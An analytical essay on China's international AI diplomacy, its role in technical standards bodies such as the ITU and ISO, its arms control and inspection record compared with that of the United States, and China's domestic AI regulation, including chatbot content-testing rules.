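The United States has been withdrawing from international organizations and agreements since January 2025, when Trump began leaving the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement as soon as he returned to office, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The administration rejected new WHO rules on pandemics on 18 July, as Reuters' *US rejects WHO global pandemic response accord* (2025) reported, and announced four days later that it would leave UNESCO, which has its own recommendation on AI ethics. Li Qiang proposed WAICO that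 same week. When Xi promoted WAICO at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn, the United States skipped the leaders' session, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more organizations and treaties, as WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026) noted.

Basu argues that the United States' withdrawal from international bodies gives Beijing an opening to weaken liberal norms. Those bodies include the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cyber skills. The State Department has also cut staff and money for cyber diplomacy. Basu says Chinese companies, academics and state-organized groups are filling the gap.

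American withdrawal under Trump cannot explain why China took up AI diplomacy, because China had started earlier. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) supported discussions at the UN on an international institution to govern AI, fifteen months before Trump returned to office. China had also passed its UN resolution and offered its capacity-building plan while Biden was president. The main change since 2025 is that China has become more ambitious, moving from statements and a UN resolution to a treaty organization of its own. American withdrawal may have encouraged that, though the Biden administration had also resisted a central role for the UN, which gave China a reason to build elsewhere.

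The United States also remains active in AI diplomacy. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* notes that Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented at the July 2026 meetings in Geneva, and that Pax Silica has attracted dozens of countries. The European Union signed the declaration in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

Görgen, who advises a Brazilian ministry, has a version of the vacuum argument that fits these facts better. In Görgen's view, the United States does govern AI, but through presidential orders and company proposals, "with no treaty, no charter, and no vote". This leaves other countries without a say, which China offered them. American unpredictability may also help China. Participants in a July discussion at Brookings said that many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance about access to American models after the US government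 held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

The absence of the United States, its main competitor, makes it easier for China to act, but how much China gains depends on what it wants. It gains much more if it seeks influence or customers than if it mainly wants to prevent AI accidents, because no safety agreement can work well without the country that has most of the other leading laboratories. China's readiness to build WAICO without the United States is therefore mild evidence that it seeks influence or markets. Its bilateral dialogue with the United States is mild evidence that it wants to prevent accidents. The dialogue also began earlier than the September announcement suggests. According to Xiao, Xi and Trump agreed to start it when Trump visited Beijing in May.

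### How Chinese writers explain the timing

Chinese commentators do not usually describe their country's proposals as reactions. *From solo to symphony* (2026), an article in the magazine *China Today*, says of WAICO that "the timing is no accident". It attributes the timing to rapid advances in AI and a "deficit of governance", and describes a three-year path from Xi's 2023 initiative through the UN resolution and the capacity-building plan to WAICO, but does not mention Pax Silica.

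*China Today* writes for foreigners, and a long, deliberate plan is more flattering to China than a hurried response to a rival, so the magazine has a reason to prefer that explanation. The dates partly support it, since each step built on the last. But WAICO ended up outside the UN, which makes the path less direct than the article implies.

Chinese writers are quicker to see strategy in American moves. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies told the state newspaper *Global Times* in August that Washington was drawing "a digital curtain" to split the world market. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, is more measured, but advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

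Washington released the October 2023 chip controls on the first day of Xi's Belt and Road Forum, and officials in Beijing could easily have seen the timing as a calculated insult. The American rulemaking schedule explains the date at least as well as the forum does. The controls came out ten days after the first anniversary of the 2022 rules they updated, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had drawn on public comments on those rules and a review of how they worked, which would have taken months.

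## Technical standards as a source of influence

China's role in AI standards is a good test of the claim that it wants to write the rules. A technical standard usually takes years of committee work with foreign engineers, while a government can time an announcement for effect. Some committees also publish enough for outsiders to see what China proposed and whether others accepted it.

### What a standard does

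A technical standard sets out the characteristics that a product, process or service needs to pass an evaluation. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) gives the example of bank cards, whose dimensions and electrical contacts are fixed by international standards so that a card from one country works in another country's machines. Most standards are voluntary, but they become hard to ignore once governments refer to them in regulations or buyers demand them in contracts.

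Companies that help write a standard can earn patent income from it. If following the standard requires a company's patented invention, every manufacturer that follows it needs a licence from that company. In a hypothetical case, a company that charges 50 cents per AI camera would earn $100 million a year if manufacturers sold 200 million cameras annually. Patent owners usually have to promise reasonable terms, which limits the price.

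A company whose product already fits a new standard can also start selling at once, while its rivals redesign theirs. Some technical choices are policy choices. For example, a face recognition standard might require cameras to store every face they capture, or to delete the faces they cannot match. Engineers who follow the standard will put that choice into practice even where no parliament has discussed it.

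### How a proposal becomes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one member body per country and shares its AI work with the IEC, its sister organization for electrical standards. A convenor leads a working group of experts, who write a draft for a larger committee to study. One country provides the committee's secretariat, which organizes the work. Once the committee agrees, the national bodies vote on the draft, and at least 75% of those voting must approve it (ISO, 2025). If 40 countries vote, 11 can block it. China has one vote, as does each participating EU country.

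The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency. Its members are governments, but about 900 companies, universities and other organizations also take part (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023, *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*). Study groups draft the standards and normally need consensus. Texts with policy or regulatory implications go through a "traditional" approval process, and more technical ones can take a lighter "alternative" route. African governments in particular tend to follow ITU standards because they lack the resources to write their own.

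### A face recognition proposal from start to finish

In September 2017 the state-owned China Telecom submitted *Proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems* (2017) to the ITU. This apparently began a longer project on face recognition in visual surveillance. The ITU study group had a draft by July 2018 and an updated one in October 2019. The public heard little about the project until December 2019, when the Financial Times reported on leaked proposals from China Telecom, ZTE and the camera maker Dahua, as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* recounts.

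The draft ITU standard for face recognition in surveillance systems covered uses from employee attendance to police identity checks and tracking people's movements. It had no safeguards for personal data, so the European Commission said nobody could implement it in the EU. China had proposed the lighter approval route, but the Commission, the United States, Canada and Australia objected that the subject was political. The group moved the draft to the stricter route in March 2020, according to ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems*.

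That December, China Telecom asked the study group to accept the standard. Twenty EU governments, Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and Japan opposed it. The meeting's chair, a China Telecom employee, seemed to have difficulty accepting the lack of consensus, according to Delimatsis and colleagues. In April 2021 the group agreed to stop work on the standard.

The chair's position was evidently not enough to overcome determined opposition, but the opponents stopped only one project. The same two editors continued with ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018), and the study group also carried forward ITU's *Protocols for intelligent video surveillance systems*, whose listed supporters are all Chinese. Both took the lighter route. A company that wants to sell surveillance cameras can therefore make progress with standards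 for vehicle recognition and data formats while the facial recognition standard is blocked.

### China's declared aims

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a national standards strategy in October 2021. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards work, summarizes the strategy's aim as moving China from adopting standards to leading them (*China Standardization*, 2026). The strategy also seeks to align 85% of China's domestic standards with international ones. The United States Studies Centre points out that China could do this either by adopting foreign standards or by getting its own accepted abroad.

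China's 2024 guidelines for AI standards call for at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and, more modestly, participation in at least 20 international ones, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). The same report lists the Global AI Governance Initiative among the four policy documents that guide China's AI standards work, so officials connect the diplomacy with technical standards, at least on paper.

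### Posts and proposals

China has gained many posts in standards bodies, but the United States and Europe still hold more. The table uses figures from SESEC (including its *Participation in ISO*), the United States Studies Centre, ISO and Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher.

| Measure | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO secretariats, 2021 | 68 | 98 | Germany 132, France 79, UK 77 |
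| IEC secretariats, 2024 | 15 | 27 | Germany 38 |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | Convenors of 2 of 5 working groups, December 2025 | Secretariat | One convenor, from Ireland, in mid-2025 |

By early 2026 China had 104 ISO secretariats, the fourth most of any country, and more than 14,000 experts, the most of any country. The United States has more than 100 secretariats, according to ANSI's *US Secretariats*. Members of the OECD, mostly rich democracies, still held 84% of ISO's secretariats and convenorships in 2023. China also has fewer leadership posts than its patents and scientific papers would predict, while European countries have more than theirs would predict. However, Chinese subsidies may inflate China's patent and paper counts.

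In the AI committee, Chinese experts have led six published standards and are leading five more. ISO credits the committee with 59 standards that contribute to the UN's development goals. If those 59 are most of the committee's output, Chinese experts have led about a tenth of it.

China is more prominent at the ITU. Chinese companies' share of annual contributions to telecommunications standards rose from 4% in 2002 to 55% in 2021. The Government of China (2026) counts 25 Chinese experts as chairs or vice-chairs of ITU groups.

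It is harder to establish how often other countries accept Chinese proposals. China submitted 880 proposals to international bodies and led 532 standards between 2021 and 2025, according to SESEC's *Major Outcomes of China's International Standardization During 14th Five-Year Plan*. The second number is 60% of the first, but this is not a success rate, because some of the 532 standards probably began before 2021 and many of the 880 proposals are unfinished. The same article also puts the number of standards China led at 1,079, without explaining the difference. The "adoption rate" of over 94% that officials report measures China's own use of international standards.

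Getting a proposal onto the agenda is fairly easy. In December 2025, the ITU's security study group accepted 55 of 65 proposed projects from all members, or 85%. Face recognition also got onto the agenda, so counts of proposals and new projects exaggerate influence.

### Liu Shaoshan's route around the committees

In *China's AI Gambit*, a translation of a June 2025 essay, Liu argues that China should rely less on competing within ISO and export its standards inside open-source code. The model for this approach is TCP/IP, the protocols that carry data across the internet. Liu founded a robotics company and runs a centre for AI-powered robotics in Shenzhen.

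In 1982 the US Department of Defense made TCP/IP its standard for military communications. Every computer on its network had to switch by 1 January 1983 or lose its connection. The government also paid contractors and universities to write working versions for the main types of computer. Berkeley included one in its version of Unix, so universities that installed that system also got TCP/IP. From 1986 a government-backed academic network spread TCP/IP further. American engineers led the groups that developed the protocols.

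Liu wants Chinese developers to do something similar by publishing code that contains Chinese interfaces, model formats and tests, and shipping it with hardware to emerging markets. For example, a Brazilian company might build a robot arm with a free Chinese control system, and a local sensor maker could then adopt the system's data format to sell to that company. If the next robot maker chose the same format because compatible sensors were already on sale, the format would become a standard without a vote.

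Spreading a standard through open-source software avoids vetoes by rival governments but gives China less control, because users can remove features they dislike or develop their own version. Many open-source licences also grant the necessary patent rights for free, so a popular format may earn no royalties. A standard set by an international committee takes longer but has more legal weight, because World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards.

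The history of TCP/IP supports Liu on one important point. ISO's official network protocols, which many governments endorsed, lost to TCP/IP because it already had working code. The comparison is weaker on government power, since the US government could order its own military network to switch but China cannot give orders to a Brazilian robot maker. Liu also has a personal interest in the plan, because it recommends a robotics platform that Liu helped develop.

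AI agents may be the next test. By December 2025 China's AI standards committee was drafting nine documents on agents, covering subjects such as identity codes and how agents find one another. But American companies can use Liu's method too. In 2024 Anthropic open-sourced its protocol for connecting AI models to tools, and other companies quickly adopted it.

### New IP and the limits of numbers

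China had already tried to replace TCP/IP, the internet's core protocols, through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). In September 2019, Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to study a "New IP". Huawei argued that the existing protocols were unsuited to new applications. European governments replied that they saw no evidence of this, and that any new protocol should be developed in the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers, companies and civil society can all take part. They also feared that a centrally controlled design would split the internet into separate local networks.

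About 100 Chinese participants attended a meeting on the proposal in December 2020, and Burundi supported it on behalf of ten African countries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and every EU member opposed it. The study group found no consensus and ended the discussion. *Standardisation in practice*, by the Dutch think tank Clingendael, attributes the failure to a lack of technical detail as well as political resistance.

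ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues in *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) that the ITU's government membership lets authoritarian states promote standards that harm human rights. The risk is real, but government membership also allowed Western states to block both New IP and the face recognition standard. These cases are therefore better evidence that China sought influence than that it gained it.

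### Low-value proposals and commercial motives

China is often criticized for submitting too many weak proposals. In a US government study, American companies and other participants said that dozens of "low-quality proposals" were flooding ITU groups, the United States Studies Centre reports. The study found ISO and the IEC much more robust, with little increase in effective Chinese influence there.

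State incentives help explain why China submits so many proposals to the ITU. The government has offered companies subsidies or tax credits based on how many proposals they submit or experts they send, which gives them a reason to split one good idea into several proposals. Li Aixian, a former vice president of the China National Institute of Standardization, makes a similar complaint about domestic standards. Industry associations have produced more than 400 for drones, and often put speed and quantity ahead of rigour. The large number of weak proposals may therefore come from officials trying to meet targets as much as from a plan to control the ITU.

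Companies have their own reasons to take part in standards work. In April 2026, Huawei, Alibaba, SenseTime and others met officials in Beijing to discuss the problems Chinese AI companies face abroad. They concluded that standards had become critical for market access and compliance, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). Much of China's standards diplomacy is also about trade. The successes SESEC lists include an agreement with 44 Belt and Road countries to recognize a Chinese standard for cast-iron pipe fittings.

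These companies are hard to separate from the state. In May 2025, the industry ministry, China Telecom and ZTE jointly submitted a paper on AI to the ITU (ITU, *Coordinated implementation of WTSA Resolution 101 on AI technologies*, 2025). China's market regulator also screens institutions that want to host IEC secretariats (SESEC, *SAMR Announces Preliminary Approvals for Chinese Institutions Seeking Key IEC Roles*, 2026). Yet three of the 11 bids it provisionally approved in April 2026 were for the same secretariat, so Chinese institutions compete with one another even under state supervision.

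Western governments also work with their companies on standards. The 2023 American strategy says standards should "reflect our values" and help US industry compete. A Chinese engineer who proposes a standard that suits Huawei may be doing much the same job as an American engineer who proposes one that suits Cisco. The engineer's motive matters less for New IP, which a ministry co-proposed, than for a standard on data quality.

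### Safety standards

Chinese experts led the work on ISO/IEC TS 8200, a standard for keeping AI systems under control. It went from an early proposal in August 2021 to publication in April 2024, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024* (2024). It covers how operators can observe a system's state, when and how a human or another outside agent should take control, what resources the transfer takes, and how to test that it works. The standard gives "controllable" an engineering meaning, whereas Chinese officials often use the word vaguely. The project began two years before the Global AI Governance Initiative, so China did not start it to support that campaign. Canada has since adopted the text as a national standard (AI Standards Hub's *CSA ISO/IEC TS 8200*).

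China is also leading an international standard on the risks of generative AI. Engineers from Alibaba Cloud who contribute to it have proposed a Chinese national standard that uses the same framework. But they told colleagues in December 2025 that the international specifications were unlikely to suit China directly, and many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version first to gain an advantage.

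A government can rationally want a common technical standard and also want that standard to be its own. Suppose China and Europe each require a different safety test, and each test costs a company $1 million. A company that sells in both markets pays $2 million, and a common test would halve that. If the common test were China's, Chinese companies might save another $200,000 because they already had the equipment, and European companies would save the same amount if it were Europe's. These figures are invented, but in such a case both sides gain much more from agreeing on a test than from having their own test chosen.

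Almost any government can use the same method for shutting down a faulty AI system, but a shared test for harmful political content is harder to agree on because governments differ over what counts as harm. China and Europe have both drawn on the same international guidance for managing AI risks, though China's standard also treats "information cocoons" as a safety risk.

Cooperation on safety standards also crosses some political divides. Yuan Zhang of China Telecom, apparently one of the editors of the face recognition draft, leads an Asia-Pacific proposal for ITU work on AI safety and trustworthiness, with help from experts in India, Malaysia and Iran (APT's *New Res (AI)*). Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of Europe's AI standards committee, spoke at a standards forum during the 2026 WAIC (CEN-CENELEC, 2026).

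Harmonizing technical standards is one of WAICO's functions, so it could strengthen this cooperation or compete with it. It would strengthen cooperation by helping members use ISO and ITU safety standards, which Western experts helped write and Western governments could have opposed. If it promoted Chinese national versions instead, China could spread its standards without Western consent.

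## What China's arms control and transparency record suggests

An agreement to limit advanced AI might require China to give up something it considers vital and to admit foreign inspectors. Technical standards rarely require either, so China's record on weapons treaties is a better guide than its record on standards to how it would treat such an agreement. Its arms control record is mixed, since it admits international inspectors to its chemical plants but has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal.

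### Treaties and inspections

China stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than two decades and called it discriminatory. The treaty lets countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons and bars all other members from having them. China's first test was in 1964, so it could join in 1992 without giving up any warheads. It accepted limits on nuclear exports but was slow to enforce them. In 1995 a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for enriching uranium at a laboratory closed to international inspectors. After American protests, China promised in 1996 not to help such facilities.

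In 1996, China was among the first to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, after carrying out 45 nuclear tests, according to the reference article *China and weapons of mass destruction*. The treaty has never entered into force because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and several, including China and the United States, have not.

In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test-ban treaty's monitoring network recorded two small seismic events near China's test site that day. Both were far weaker than a 500-ton explosion, which the network can reliably identify, and its operators could not establish the cause. China called the accusation groundless. A Norwegian monitoring group said one event could have been a small natural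 earthquake.

China's best record is on chemical weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in 1997, must declare plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors check the declarations on site. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, reports 701 inspections in China by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants. China has had more inspections than any other member, partly because it has declared the most industrial sites. But visits to declared plants reveal little about undeclared ones. Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice, though none has done so.

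The Biological Weapons Convention, which China joined in 1984, has no inspectors. Governments spent six years negotiating a protocol to add them, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said it would expose commercial and military secrets without catching violators. China still calls for a binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". Such a protocol would demand a lot of China if it came into force, but supporting it has required little of China while the United States blocked it.

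### Did the treaties cost China anything?

In *Social States* (2008), Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues that China accepted some real limits on its power without a clear material reward. He studied Chinese diplomacy in security institutions from 1980 to 2000 and found that the more officials took part, the more they accepted commitments that constrained China. Johnston looks for three processes: newcomers may copy established members before working out whether doing so serves them, they may seek praise and avoid shame, or others' arguments may persuade them.

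The test ban is one of Johnston's main examples of China's wish for a good reputation. By 1996 the United States had carried out over 1,000 tests and had better means of simulating new ones, so a ban would keep China in a weaker position. Rabia Akhtar, reviewing work by the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, likewise reads him as suggesting that China put itself at a technological disadvantage by signing. China was not paid to sign, and in Johnston's account its leaders did not want to be blamed for wrecking a treaty that most of the world supported.

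A less flattering interpretation is that China joins agreements once their limits no longer constrain it. China conducted six more nuclear tests after negotiations on the nuclear test ban opened in January 1994, and announced a halt only on the day of its last test, eight weeks before signing. Kristensen and colleagues report that China's tests in the 1990s helped it develop the smaller warhead that now arms some of its long-range missiles. China had also reportedly stopped producing plutonium for weapons in the mid-1980s, well before it endorsed negotiations on a treaty to ban such production.

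These accounts are compatible. China gave up less by signing after it had completed its test series, but it still gave something up, because significantly different warheads would probably require new test explosions.

China's behavior when an old commitment becomes inconvenient is a better test of the accounts. China has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017, and it has since been building reactors and reprocessing plants that could supply a larger arsenal. The reports were voluntary, so China broke no treaty by stopping, but the timing supports the less flattering account. China's record on the test ban slightly favors Johnston's account. China has been expanding its nuclear forces for years and might well want new warhead designs, yet nobody has shown that it has resumed testing.

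Johnston's explanation also depends on how other countries behave. In 1996 China risked being the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers to reject the test ban. It would not be alone in rejecting strict international rules for AI, because the United States opposes them too.

### The American record

The United States has accepted much more intrusive nuclear inspections than China has, but it has also left more treaties.

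| Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | Signed in 1996, has not ratified | Signed in 1996; Senate rejected it in 1999 |
| Chemical weapons inspections | 701 by the end of 2024 | Accepts them, but a 1998 law lets the president refuse one on security grounds |
| Verifying the biological weapons ban | Supports a binding protocol | Rejected the draft protocol in 2001 |
| Limits on nuclear forces | Has never accepted a numerical limit | Limits under treaties with Moscow, the last of which expired in February 2026 |
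| Size of nuclear arsenal | Has never disclosed it | Has disclosed it in some years, including 2024 |
| Withdrawals | None from the treaties above | Left treaties on missile defence in 2002 and intermediate-range missiles in 2019 |

New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, let Russian inspectors visit American missile and bomber bases. China has never opened its nuclear forces to a rival in this way. But the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) blames President Trump for letting New START expire without trying to negotiate a successor, and for rejecting Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits. China's white paper criticizes the United States for withdrawing from two other treaties, though China was never a party to either and had no limits of its own to abandon.

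A government that expects China to drop an AI agreement once it becomes inconvenient should expect much the same of the United States. The American record on inspection is more encouraging, because Washington accepted inspections by Moscow, an enemy with an arsenal of similar size, when each side could inspect the other.

### Secrecy as protection for a weaker power

China's main argument for nuclear secrecy is that it has far fewer weapons than the United States or Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. The United States and Russia together had about 10,500, including retired ones.

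A small force deters an attack only if some of it would survive one. Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers and its enemy can destroy 95% of those it finds. If the enemy finds all 100, five survive, but if 40 stay hidden, 43 survive, which is enough for a terrible retaliation. Even publishing the total would help the enemy work out whether it had found every launcher.

In the white paper, the Chinese government says that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suit each country's circumstances. It considers openness about "intentions and policies" the most useful kind at present, and presents its promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the best example. But other countries cannot check a promise about intentions. Rust (2025) writes in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that more detailed transparency about the arsenal "was never likely" in the document.

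China does share some information, but only with some countries. In September 2024 it warned the United States, France and others before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific, but it did not warn Japan or the Philippines, which are much closer.

Secrecy also leads rivals to assume the worst. In 1984 American military intelligence projected that China could have more than 800 warheads within ten years. A 1999 study projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate for that year was in the low 200s. Secrecy is becoming harder to maintain. Researchers using commercial satellite images have found a total of 320 new missile silos in three fields, and the Chinese government has barely acknowledged them.

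China makes the same argument about relative size when it refuses nuclear talks. In October 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said it would be unfair to expect China to make the same disarmament commitments as the United States and Russia, according to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az. The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026) describes this as a long-standing Chinese position. The argument weakens as China's arsenal grows. The Pentagon expects the arsenal to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030, although even the highest earlier American projection, 1,500 by 2035, was less than half the current US stockpile.

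China's position may be shifting slightly. Xi, Trump and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xi's statement did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But the leaders announced no limits, and Trump said that morning that China would stop building weapons only if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. That would be more than half of the US military stockpile.

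Some of the reasons for nuclear secrecy would also apply to AI. A country that is behind may not want to reveal how few advanced chips it has, and one that gets chips despite American export controls has good reason to hide its suppliers. But the need to survive a first strike is no reason to hide failed safety tests, because disclosing them does not help a rival destroy the model. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, while no government publishes its warhead designs. The weights still reveal little about the training data, unreleased models or what the army does with the technology.

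### A narrow ban on autonomous weapons

China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons since 2018, but has defined them so narrowly that the ban might cover almost nothing. Xu Peixi, writing in the publication of Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, lists five features from China's proposal that April:

- The weapon is lethal.
- It works without human intervention throughout its task.
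- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It evolves, learning in ways that can go beyond what humans expect.

China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would apply only to weapons with five features, one of which is that they cannot be stopped once started. It would not cover a drone that finds, selects and kills people without human approval if its operator could still call it back. Few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off, so China would give up little by renouncing one. China also proposed in 2018 to ban only the use of such weapons, leaving countries free to develop them. In a 2022 paper, China separated "unacceptable" weapons, which states should prohibit, from "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. To be unacceptable, a weapon must still have at least the same five features.

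China has been more open than the United States to new legal rules on autonomous weapons. Xu reports that China doubts whether existing humanitarian law is adequate for these weapons, partly because a machine may be unable to judge whether an attack is proportionate. The United States has argued that existing law already applies and that smarter weapons can spare civilians. In 2019, both countries accepted principles that included human responsibility for decisions to use weapons.

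China has avoided committing itself in UN votes. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. China abstained and Russia voted against. The United States voted in favour but opposed a similar resolution two years later.

In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, China's preferred forum for discussing AI weapons, failed to start treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". They agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also names the United States and Russia as opponents of a stronger result. Because both countries objected, China did not have to reveal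 whether it would have accepted a binding treaty.

### Military AI summits and the nuclear statement

Outside the UN, governments have also held three summits on responsible military AI, each ending with a non-binding text. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, compares support for the three texts. The 2026 total below is the number of countries listed in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

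| Summit | Countries endorsing | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

The Seoul text, which China did not endorse, called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China evidently did not object to that principle, because Xi affirmed it with President Biden two months later. It may have disliked other passages. It may also have objected to an American ally being the host, but it had already endorsed a text in The Hague, where another American ally was host.

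The United States and China both declined to join the military AI declaration at the 2026 summit. Afterward, a *Beijing Daily* reporter attributed the American refusal to strategic calculation, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Spain's list of countries that joined includes some of China's partners, among them Georgia, Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal, which all signed the WAICO agreement that July.

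Xi and Biden affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022 and had been urging China and Russia to do the same. The statement was still useful because it was the first time the Chinese and American leaders had agreed on any limit to military AI.

The Lima statement probably did not require China to change anything. The Chinese leadership already keeps nuclear decisions in very few hands and is unlikely to want to delegate them to a machine. The statement is also narrow. If an AI warning system mistakenly reported incoming missiles and a leader had five minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, but would base it on the false report. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in nuclear command systems mainly does support work such as maintenance and training,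 but all the nuclear powers keep these systems so secret that outsiders cannot check. China's 2025 white paper does not mention the Lima statement, though it says that humans must have ultimate responsibility for weapons.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Nuclear secrecy is the most alarming part of China's record, but an AI agreement need not require the same kind of disclosure. Reporting AI accidents would require much less disclosure than publishing the size of its arsenal, while an agreement limiting the most capable models would require much more, because inspectors might need to see how a company trained a model and how much computing power it used. Chinese officials could reasonably fear that this information would help American competitors or the people who enforce American export controls.

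China is also closer to the United States in AI than in nuclear weapons. It has less than a fifth as many nuclear warheads, while its best AI models are some months behind. A weaker power usually resists a freeze that would keep it behind, and the less flattering account of the test ban suggests that China would try to finish its most important work before accepting one. But China signed the test ban while still behind, so being behind does not rule out an agreement.

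Violations of an AI agreement would be harder to detect than violations of most arms control agreements. Satellites can find a missile silo, and seismometers can detect all but the smallest nuclear tests. A satellite can also find a large data centre, but it can't show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or recommending videos. Someone can also copy a finished model onto a few drives, which is impossible with a warhead. Inspectors would therefore need access to the buildings, the computers and probably the staff. Biological weapons present a similar problem, since a small laboratory can make either a vaccine or a pathogen, and governments have never agreed on inspections for them.

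The chemical inspections are the most encouraging precedent. They show that China can accept foreign inspectors at hundreds of commercial sites when every member follows the same rules and the inspectors protect trade secrets. However, China gave up little of military value by renouncing chemical weapons, and its leaders regard AI as central to national power. A universal agreement covering declared civilian laboratories is therefore much more plausible than one that lets Americans examine military systems.

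China might also suspend cooperation over an unrelated dispute. It held arms control talks with the United States in November 2023 and then declined to continue them, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. The United States likewise broke off its nuclear dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Beijing or Washington could similarly suspend the channel for AI incidents that they agreed to in September 2026, though they would probably need it most when relations were at their worst.

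## Whether domestic policy matches the international message

If China's leaders want AI to stay under human control, as they tell other countries, they can already require this of Chinese laboratories without any foreign government's consent. So far they have regulated the content that AI systems produce much more strictly than any dangerous capabilities the systems might have.

### What the law requires

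China has mostly regulated AI one use at a time. Since March 2022, companies that recommend content by algorithm have had to let users switch off personalization. If their services could sway public opinion, they must also register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Rules on synthetic media followed, then rules on generative AI in 2023. Since September 2025, companies have had to mark AI-generated content in the file's metadata and, in many cases, add a label that people can see or hear.

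A company usually has to pass a security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. But the generative AI rules do not cover systems that are not offered to the public, so they do not apply to a laboratory that trains a very capable model and uses it only internally.

Regulators adjust the rules when companies object. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final rules on humanlike AI ban virtual partners and family members for minors, but drop earlier requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. The rules are still affecting companies, and IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that some major platforms suspended their role-play agents while reviewing them.

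Enforcement is less predictable. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 2025 report by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI that calls enforcement "selective and uneven", with regulators working in campaigns. Courts have also been fairly lenient with software companies. Yablonskaya, in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that under a recent Supreme People's Court opinion, a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. The court expects more care from providers when their software is more autonomous.

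### Testing content and testing capabilities

China's 2023 initiative called for a testing and assessment system based on risk levels. Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan present China's rules on algorithms and generative AI as part of how it puts such ideas into practice. This description is fair for risks from content, but much less so for risks from a model's capabilities.

In 2024, China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, set out how to test a chatbot's content. A company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. Staff then check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones, so a company cannot pass by making it refuse everything.

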